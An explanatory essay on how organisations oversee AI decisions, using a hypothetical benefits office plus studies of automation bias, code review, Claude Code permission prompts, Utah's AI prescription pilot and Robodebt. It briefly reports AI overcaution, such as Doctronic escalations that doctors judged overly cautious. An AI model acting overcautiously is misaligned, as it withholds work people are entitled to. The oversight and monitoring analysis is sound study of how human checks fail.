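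The safest default depends on the consequences of waiting. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Aurora's lorries pull off the road if no specialist responds. That is usually safe for one vehicle, but the San Francisco blackout showed that many stopped vehicles can become a hazard. According to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars. Provisional support has a similar weakness, since the office can easily afford it for ten late claims but perhaps not for 300.

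### When the same exception keeps coming back

Handlers can solve the same problem every day without anyone removing its cause. The office should therefore make one person responsible for each recurring cause, with authority to change a form or a rule, or to demand a correction from the AI's supplier. The 150 overtime referrals take 62.5 hours a month. The person responsible for them might propose that the AI average income over three months before it applies the limit. The warehouse worker's average would be 1,540, and she would get her award without a referral.

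The owner can test this rule on last month's referrals. Suppose it disagrees with the handlers on 12 of the 150 claims. Even if the handlers were right every time, the rule's error rate would be 8%, which is below the 10% at which a review is worth its cost, so the rule looks worth adopting. But 150 claims are too few to be confident that the true error rate is below 10%, so the owner should test the rule on several months of referrals first.

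After the blackout, Waymo made this kind of change by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It explained that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment. The change should prevent another backlog, but it also removes a human check. Fewer requests would not show that the cars were crossing more safely. To find that out, Waymo has to examine the crossings its assistants no longer see, just as the benefits office has to keep sampling the overtime claims its new rule settles.

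A correction can also fail. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June 2026 because its software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. In November its cars again drove into a closed section of freeway, and the state barred its driverless cars from all California freeways until Waymo could show that it had fixed the problem. The owner of a recurring cause should keep it open until several months pass without a repeat, and restore the referrals if the errors return.

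## Reviewers who approve each recommendation

Sign-off review becomes less useful as the AI improves, though managers often regard it as the safest arrangement because a person must approve every recommendation. The reviewer has fewer errors to catch, she has more correct recommendations that she could wrongly overrule, and she probably gets worse at noticing the errors that remain.

### When sign-off reduces errors

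A review of every claim reduces errors only when eh, the share of recommendations that reviewers put right, exceeds (1 − e)f, the share that they spoil. Solving for e gives the error rate above which sign-off helps:

e > f/(h + f)

At the benefits office, where h is 50% and f is 1%, the break-even point is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 claims as the AI improves and the reviewers stay the same.

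| AI's error rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Net errors removed | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 155 | 72% |
| 3% | 150 | 97 | 53 | 61% |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 2 | 51% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | −49 | 34% |

With an error rate of 1%, the office pays for 500 hours of review and ends the month with 149 wrong decisions, compared with 100 without review. If the reviewers still made as many right decisions wrong, they would have to catch 99 of the 100 errors to break even. If they still caught only half the errors, they would have to make no more than about one right decision in 200 wrong.

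The last column of the table suggests that agreeing with a good AI isn't always laziness. When the AI is wrong 1% of the time, two out of three overrides are mistakes, so a reviewer with a mild doubt is usually right to ignore it. But if she gets used to ignoring her doubts, she will also ignore the ones that would have caught an error. If h falls to 30% and f to 0.3%, the reviewers spend 500 hours correcting 30 errors and creating 30 new ones, so the total number of errors stays the same.

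### Why reviewers catch fewer errors

Automation bias takes two forms in this job. A reviewer may approve a refusal because the AI proposed it, even though the payslip on her screen contradicts it. She may also overlook a missing document because the AI didn't flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation and then on medical decision support. It adds that generative AI might strengthen the bias, because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves. However, none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

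Rare errors are also harder to catch. In the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe's visual-search experiments, people missed a larger share of the target objects in images when targets were rare. Checking a claim differs from searching an image, but a sign-off reviewer has a similar reason to stop looking early, since she has found no error in almost every claim so far. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the reverse possibility. If an AI sorts mammograms so that a radiologist's list contains more cancers than usual, her threshold for reporting an abnormality may shift without her noticing. An office that measured its catch rate when the AI was wrong 3% of the time therefore can't assume the same catch rate when the AI is wrong 1% of the time.

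The work also becomes more monotonous. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each claim and catches half the errors works 200 minutes for each error she catches when e is 3%. When e is 1%, she spends ten hours approving claims for each error she catches. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed had to review only five conversations a week, and repetitiveness was still among their main complaints.

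Finally, approving a recommendation takes less effort than rejecting it, because a reviewer needs no reason to approve. An office can shorten the form that reviewers fill in after an override, but reviewers still have to work out what is wrong with the recommendation.

### Radiologists shown wrong readings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much wrong advice affects professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

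For the radiologists, h in the formula is the share of mammograms with a wrong suggestion that they still rated correctly, and f is the share with a right suggestion that they rated incorrectly. The last two columns below apply these rates to 1,000 mammograms with the same proportion of wrong suggestions, 30%.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Errors corrected | Right suggestions spoiled |
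|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59 | 142 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 74 | 131 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 137 | 124 |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly, even though nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong. The calculation is harsh on the radiologists, because a rating one step away from the reference answer counts as an error even if the patient would have received the same care. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the results directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. Even so, the large fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion is strong evidence that training and experience don't remove automation bias.

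A later study found a similar effect when the AI missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed the readers looked less often and for less time, so they were not merely deferring to the AI after a full examination.

Experience gave better protection against AI errors in a small 2025 study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. A benefits office that keeps requiring staff to approve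 each recommendation should therefore give that job to senior staff, though they are also the people it most needs for difficult claims.

### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

Some errors are invisible to a person who reviews one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was unqualified, included to disguise the purpose of the experiment. Participants had four minutes for each shortlist, and the researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial preference.

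Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so participants were not just using the AI to justify their own preferences. Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious.

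With three places and four good candidates, two from each group, every sensible shortlist has two people from one group and one from the other. No single shortlist is wrong, so the bias appears only across many of them. Each participant saw four shortlists, and the hiring was hypothetical, so a recruiter who remembers many past shortlists and is filling a real vacancy might do better. Even so, an employer that wants to find this kind of bias has to compare many decisions, which is hard for someone approving them one by one.

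Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for an experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose between applicants in 12 pairs and were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done in an earlier task. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

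The professionals knew which kind of AI they had. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. Those professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, partly because professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

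The generic AI was also more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%, so people paid by results may have had a reason to follow it. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the AI's advice in only 55% of cases. An auditor who saw this would probably conclude, correctly, that they were exercising judgment, but their judgment did not stop the discrimination. The experiment also shows that f matters for fairness as well as accuracy, because reviewers can turn a fair recommendation into an unfair decision.

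### Code review after AI sped up the writing

Software companies have used sign-off for years. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reads and approves it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this system at a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

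The developers reached the target after ten months. By then the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month and handled most of the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

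It is uncertain how much harm, if any, this did. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by bug fixes than by new features from the same author. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though such measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. Perhaps the reviews that ended in silent approval had never caught much, or perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did. In either case, the company could not have told from its approval records how much protection it had lost.

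Findings from open-source projects are less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although outsiders' changes would seem to need more checking.

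When people do review AI-written code, they may work harder on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers took 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That fits the company's experience if reviewers examine some changes closely and approve the rest with little scrutiny, a difference that an average over all approvals would not show.

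### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run code for a user, may ask the user to approve individual commands. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users weren't reading the prompts.

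Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with known answers. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start.

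Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. The post also gives h for the automated check but not f, the rate at which auto mode blocks safe commands. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Users had already been removing the sign-off themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, attributes this to "approval fatigue".

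Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of the plans. They may have rejected some because they preferred another approach, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. But users see plans less often than commands, and they usually have an opinion about a plan.

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, has argued that people cannot reliably approve an agent's actions one after another. He told The Register that they start out doing a good job but soon do a poor one, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Amazon prefers to limit in advance what each agent may do and to hold the person who deployed it responsible for the outcome.

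Brandwine relied on an analogy and his own experience rather than data, but Anthropic's test suggests the same conclusion. Amazon has kept human approval, however. The security blog of AWS, its cloud business, advises customers to require a person's approval before a pull request reaches production. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of outages. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved AI tools directly, and blamed an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal page. Brandwine's view is compatible with these practices, because a finished change gives a reviewer far more to judge than a single command does.

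### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all wrong decisions equally. Suppose the AI's error rate is 1% and the benefits office requires sign-off only for the 2,000 refusals the AI proposes each month. Reviewers reverse 10 of the 20 wrongful refusals but mistakenly approve about 20 claims that deserved refusal, so wrong decisions rise by about 10. If a wrongful refusal does 2,000 of harm and a wrongful award 400, the reviewers prevent 20,000 of harm and cause about 8,000. The reviews cost 4,800 at three minutes each, so sign-off is worth keeping here even though it adds errors.

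The formula also treats the error rate e as fixed, but the prospect of review may keep it low. A programmer who expects a colleague to read her code may write it more carefully, and an AI supplier may test more thoroughly if it knows that the customer checks each result. If removing sign-off raised the AI's error rate from 1% to 1.5%, the office would have 150 wrong decisions without review, compared with 149 with it. Review could also raise the error rate, since people who rely on a later check may become careless. An office can find out only by removing sign-off for some kinds of claim and watching the error rate.

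The formula also leaves out dignity, responsibility and legal duties. *Better together* connects human oversight with fairness through accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems whatever the formula's result, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that the act explicitly mentions the danger of over-relying on AI. An office under such a duty can't remove the review, so it should try to reduce the harm that its reviewers do.

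### Changing the screen and the workload

The simplest remedy is a forced delay, in which the approve button stays inactive for, for example, ten seconds. At 10,000 claims a month, this takes up to 28 hours. It would prevent approvals as fast as those of Cigna's doctors, but a reviewer can wait for the button without reading the claim. Indirect evidence suggests that more time alone does little to improve reviews. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had four minutes for each shortlist, and the Greek teachers who failed to correct wrong marks were under no time pressure.

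There is a better case for asking the reviewer to answer first, since she cannot follow a figure she hasn't seen. If she had to record a view on the whole claim, sign-off would become something close to discretionary review, and three minutes is too short for that. The office could instead ask her to type in the monthly income from the payslip before the AI's figure appears, so that the screen can alert her when the AI has read 1,300 as 13,000. This would take 30 seconds a claim, or 83 hours a month, which is a sixth of the budget. It would not help with the warehouse worker's overtime, because the AI read that figure correctly but misjudged what it meant.

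Highlighting the right line of a payslip saves the reviewer a search, but it can also draw attention away from the rest of the page. The radiologists who missed cancers that the AI had not marked had looked less closely at those images. Explaining the AI's reasoning is not enough either, since the professionals in the European study saw the weight it gave to gender and followed its recommendations anyway. The office might do better to highlight evidence against the recommendation, such as the lower income on the claimant's form. A reviewer would then have to dismiss a specific objection before approving.

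Smaller batches should reduce fatigue. An office could limit sign-off to an hour at a time, with other work in between. But Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so a short batch doesn't guarantee attention. Faas and colleagues found that tutors' work became more stimulating when a filter let them choose which conversations to concentrate on. Sign-off reviewers don't have that choice, because each recommendation needs their approval.

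All of these remedies aim mainly to raise h. When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, even a large rise is not enough unless f falls as well. The office could reduce f by having a second person check each override before it takes effect. If this person stops 80% of the mistaken overrides and 10% of the correct ones, the office corrects 45 errors and creates about 20, a net gain of 25 instead of a loss of 49. Checking 149 overrides for 25 minutes each takes 62 hours. The check must not take up the reviewers' time or count against them, or they may stop overriding.

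The office should first try any remedy on some of its reviewers and use seeded cases to compare their catch rate and false-override rate with those of the other reviewers.

### When to replace sign-off

An office should reconsider sign-off when the AI's error rate approaches f/(h + f), after adjusting for unequal harms. If the remaining errors are concentrated in claims that the AI or a fixed rule can identify, exception handling is better. Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 10,000 claims, and 45 of these errors are among the 300 claims it is least sure about. If caseworkers decide those 300 and get 5% wrong, they make 15 errors. With the 55 errors in the other claims, that makes 70 wrong decisions, less than half the 149 under sign-off. The work takes 125 hours instead of 500.

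Some programmers already divide their attention in this way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 25% of the developers it surveyed used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. Its results do not suggest that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many changes. If each developer makes this choice privately, the company doesn't know which changes nobody has read. A shared routing rule would at least let the company see which ones they are.

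Sampling works well for small decisions that are easy to reverse, and for catching errors, such as racial bias, that show up only across many cases. It is a poor substitute for approving each recommendation when a single mistake can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and the benefits office should keep requiring a reviewer's approval for refusals that could lead to someone losing their home.

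Where the office still requires sign-off, it can ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Instead of approving 150 overtime decisions a month, a senior caseworker could approve the rule that averages income over three months. She would have enough time to examine the rule and, like the users who rejected Claude Code's plans, would probably have an opinion about it.

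## Checking routine decisions after the AI has made them

The benefits office's AI settles 8,800 claims a month without a person reviewing them first, and gets about 120 of them wrong. The office can only estimate the number of errors by having validators check some of the claims afterwards. The validators usually also watch for changes in the claims or the results, answer claimants who challenge a decision, and stop the AI when something has gone badly wrong.

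### What a random sample can show

Suppose a validator checks n claims picked at random and the AI is wrong on a share e of all such claims. The chance that she finds no errors is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If she finds no errors in a sample of n claims, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. At any higher rate, a sample that size would have less than about a 5% chance of being clean. A clean sample of 300 therefore supports an error rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean claims, or 1,250 hours at 25 minutes each.

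The office's true error rate is 1.36%, so a sample of 300 decisions should contain about 4 errors, and the chance of finding none is under 2%. But finding 4 errors in one sample is consistent with a wide range of error rates.

| Errors found in 300 claims | Share of the sample | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
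| 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |

After a typical month, the office can say only that the AI is wrong on fewer than 3% of the claims it settles. If the AI and the claims have stayed the same, the office can combine three typical months, with 12 errors in 900 checked claims, and lower that limit to about 2.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the validator recognises every error. If she sees the AI's decision and catches only half of the wrong ones, a sample of 300 with no reported errors shows only that the error rate is below 2%, not below 1%. If she also objects to 1% of the correct decisions, she will report about 5 errors a month, of which 3 are her own mistakes. Nobody would notice these mistakes because the total looks plausible. The office should therefore use blind re-review for its sample and have a second person confirm each apparent error before it counts. Checking 300 claims at 25 minutes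 each takes 125 hours and costs 6,000 a month, on top of the hours already spent on referrals.

### Where to sample more heavily

A random sample contains few of the claims that matter most. Suppose the 8,800 automatic decisions consist of 1,600 refusals, of which 3% (48) are wrong, and 7,200 approvals, of which 1% (72) are wrong. If a wrongful refusal does 2,000 units of harm and a wrongful approval does 400, refusals account for 40% of the errors but 77% of the harm. A random sample of 300 decisions would include only about 55 refusals.

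The office could instead check 150 refusals and 150 approvals. It should then expect to find 4 or 5 wrongful refusals, about three times as many as before, and 1 or 2 wrongful awards. Finding 6 errors in 300 decisions would put the AI's error rate at 2%, which is too high. To get the correct rate of 1.36%, the office has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions.

Small groups need separate samples for a similar reason. If 88 claimants a month send in handwritten forms and the AI gets 20% of their claims wrong, it makes about 18 errors. A random sample of 300 claims would include about three of the handwritten ones, and more than half the time it would contain none of the errors. If validators checked 60 of the 88, they would find about 12. However, an office has to decide in advance which groups to examine, and it may not think of handwriting until someone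 complains.

When a refusal could make someone lose their home, the validator should check it within days, because a sample drawn at the end of the month may come too late to prevent an eviction. There may be too few of these refusals to estimate an error rate, but any mistake found in time can still be corrected.

### Watching for change

Samples reveal problems slowly. If a payroll company changes the layout of its payslips on the 3rd of the month, the office may not have checked enough claims to notice until the following month. Statistics on inputs and outcomes are available every day and take no reviewing time. Useful ones include the share of claims with a missing document, the average income the AI reads, and the shares of claims it refers and refuses.

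For example, in a normal week the AI recommends refusing about 500 of 2,500 claims. Chance alone would usually put the number between 460 and 540, so a week with 600 refusals would need an explanation. The cause might be a misread payslip or a real change, such as a week of claims from people whose employer has just raised wages. The office can use the count to decide where to look, but someone then has to read 20 or 30 of the new refusals to find the cause.

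Steady counts are weaker evidence. If the government raises the income limit from 1,600 to 1,650 and nobody updates the AI, the incomes and the refusal rate will look the same as the month before, but some of the refusals will now be wrong. Input monitoring can't detect this because the inputs haven't changed, but validators can detect it by checking claims against the current rules.

The office should also record later outcomes, such as refusals overturned on appeal and awards it has to recover. These are better evidence of whether decisions were correct than any daily count, but they arrive months late and cover only the cases that someone pursued.

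### Utah's prescription renewals

When an AI is new, an organisation has no record of its errors to base a sample on. In a staged release, people therefore check every decision at first, then fewer as results come in. Utah began a pilot of this kind in January 2026 with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers about 190 drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the law technically doesn't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

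Accounts of the pilot's review stages differ. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, doctors in the first phase review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy. In the second phase, they review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, also gives the first stage as 250 patients and counts it among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and then 10% of later ones.

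By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in 250 renewals puts the error rate below 1.2%. If doctors check 250 renewals in each category, that limit applies to each category. If they check 250 patients altogether, they see little more than one patient per drug on average, and even finding no errors would be almost no evidence about any particular drug. The second phase has the same problem. Finding no errors among 1,000 patients would support an error rate below 0.3%, but finding none in a 10% sample of them would support only a rate below 3%.

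Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said doctors were in the loop while "the AI is still doing all the work", which fairly describes sign-off review. By then the state had published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and, as TechTarget reports, escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. A second doctor reviewed those requests and usually thought them unnecessary. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

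The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor examined only the renewals that the first had questioned. This second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have had second doctors re-examine some of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The remaining 3% is not an error rate, however, because a request for more information doesn't prove that there was a mistake.

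Doctors called 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, or almost 9% of all cases. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the additional approvals would be cases the earlier version had escalated as too doubtful to approve. Doctors would need to check a new set of these cases before anyone relied on the old results.

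In April, Utah's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for its immediate suspension. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a working group with the board. The pilot continued. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October there were also pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on. With a count of 250, a regulator knows when to look at the results, but a staged release also needs a rule, set beforehand, for what result would block the next stage.

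### Robodebt and the limits of complaints

Waiting for complaints would save an office the cost of sampling but miss many errors, because people who receive money they are not entitled to rarely complain, and many who are wrongly refused assume that the office is right. If one in ten of the 48 wrongly refused claimants complained and nobody else did, the benefits office would learn of only about 5 of its 120 errors. A fall in complaints would not show that the office was making fewer errors, since the complaint form might have become harder to find.

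Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a government can go badly wrong even when people complain. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the yearly income in tax records with the income people had reported each fortnight. It used simple data-matching, with no AI. Officers had previously investigated such differences themselves and could ask employers for payslips, but Robodebt removed most of that work. The agency wrote to recipients to ask for an explanation. If a recipient gave none, the software divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

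A woman who earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while earning nothing for the other half, would have a yearly income of 26,000, or an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The software would count 1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported nothing. People with irregular work were therefore the most likely to receive a false debt, and they often had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove it. At the scheme's peak, the agency started about 20,000 of these reviews a week, roughly as many as it had previously carried out in a year.

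In 2021, an Australian Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging income would need a change in the law. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

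Some people won their appeals. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these decisions nor changed the scheme, and other recipients couldn't learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each successful challenge corrected one debt, but the method stayed in use for more than two years. An office should treat a successful challenge as evidence about every similar case. If a claimant proves that the AI misread a payslip from one payroll company, someone should search for other refusals based on that company's payslips.

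Sampling would have helped only if the people checking the debts had used payslips. Checkers who accepted averaging as the correct method would have found no errors in the software's arithmetic. The benefits office faces a smaller version of this danger with its proposed rule of averaging income over three months. The rule helps the warehouse worker, whose overtime has ended. But someone who earned 2,400 in each of two months and 300 in the third, after losing most of his hours, would have an average of 1,700, and the office would refuse him support just when he needed it. The office should sample refusals made under the rule and check them against claimants' current earnings.

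### Human review on request

A right to human review helps people who know that a decision is wrong and are able to say so. Staney reports that under Colorado's new rules, when an AI output has materially influenced a decision against someone, the company must tell that person about the AI's role within 30 days of the decision. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it.

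The ban helps keep the AI's first mistake out of the review, but its scope is less clear. According to Mondaq, the October draft let tools that only summarise, translate or organise information help with a review, and the act does not count such tools as automated decision-making technology. They may therefore still be allowed.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the fullest description of the review itself, though the department revised the draft before adopting the rules. Where feasible, the reviewer would have had to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. The company would have had to suspend the outcome during the review where possible, and to give reasons based on the affected person's own evidence instead of repeating the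 system's general logic.

Two examples in the draft show why the kind of review matters. In one, a landlord's system counts rental violations against a tenant but has no record that an investigation cleared her. Rerunning the system would be useless, so the reviewer has to consider the new evidence. In the other, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked and that the applicant's credit score was too low. The warehouse worker would need the first kind of review. The AI read her payroll record and applied the limit correctly, so checking only that it worked would confirm the refusal.

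PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* notes that the adopted rules set out when companies can decline a request for a review. In the August draft, this depended on the harm, whether it could be reversed, the cost of a review and the size of the company. If the AI's decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, a review was presumed reasonable unless the company proved otherwise.

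Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers a much larger volume of decisions. Online platforms, apart from small ones, must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after the platform removes a post or suspends an account. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms must act in a timely way, but the article sets no deadline.

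The European rule lets AI do much of the work, which is hard to avoid for a platform with millions of complaints. It also lets supervisors approve the AI's answers in seconds. The benefits office would have too few reviews to justify relying on AI in this way. If 5% of the 1,600 people it refuses automatically each month asked for a review, the 80 reviews would take 33 hours at 25 minutes each. The office should also finish them well within the 45 days Colorado allows, or pay provisional support in the meantime, because rent is usually due every month.

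### Canada's impact levels

Waiting for someone to request a review is reasonable only if the harm can be undone. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has covered federal departments since 2019, applies this idea to the original decision. A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely effects of the decisions | Human involvement |
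|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate impact, likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

Other duties grow with the level too. Departments must monitor their systems' results and tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive is more useful than a general demand for human oversight because it concentrates people's time where mistakes last longest. Its weaknesses are that the department rates its own system and that a person's final decision may still be a formality.

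The assessment covers a whole system, but the benefits office could apply the same levels to types of decision. Small awards would be at level I or II, and refusals that could lead to someone losing their home would be at level III or IV. The office would then sample mainly from the refusals between these two groups, where a mistake does real harm but back payments can repair most of the damage.

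### Who may stop the system

The duty manager at the benefits office may suspend any type of automatic decision. That power is little use if she has to argue each time about whether the evidence is bad enough, so the office should agree in advance on what will trigger a suspension.

| Measure | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors in the monthly sample of 150 refusals | 10 or more | All automatic refusals |
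| Refusals recommended in a week | More than 560 | That week's refusal letters, until someone has read 30 of them |
| A wrongful refusal that cost someone their home | One confirmed case | Automatic refusals of the same type |
| Refusals checked by the end of the month | Fewer than 120 of the 150 | All automatic refusals, until the checks catch up |

With 3% of refusals wrong, the sample should contain 4 or 5 errors, and chance alone would produce 10 or more in fewer than 2% of months. A trigger of 10 errors is less reliable for catching moderate deterioration. If the error rate doubled to 6%, it would go off in only about 41% of months and have a one in three chance of missing the problem two months running. If the rate tripled, it would go off in about 87% of months. A lower trigger would find problems sooner but cause more false alarms, and after several of those managers may start to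 ignore it. The last trigger is needed because an office under pressure may skip the checks, and a month without findings would then look like a good one.

Validators are usually the first to see a fault, so each should be able to pause one type of decision for a working day while the duty manager investigates. Pharmacists in Utah have a similar power over single prescriptions, since they can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor. The state's licensing board wanted the whole pilot stopped but could only request it.

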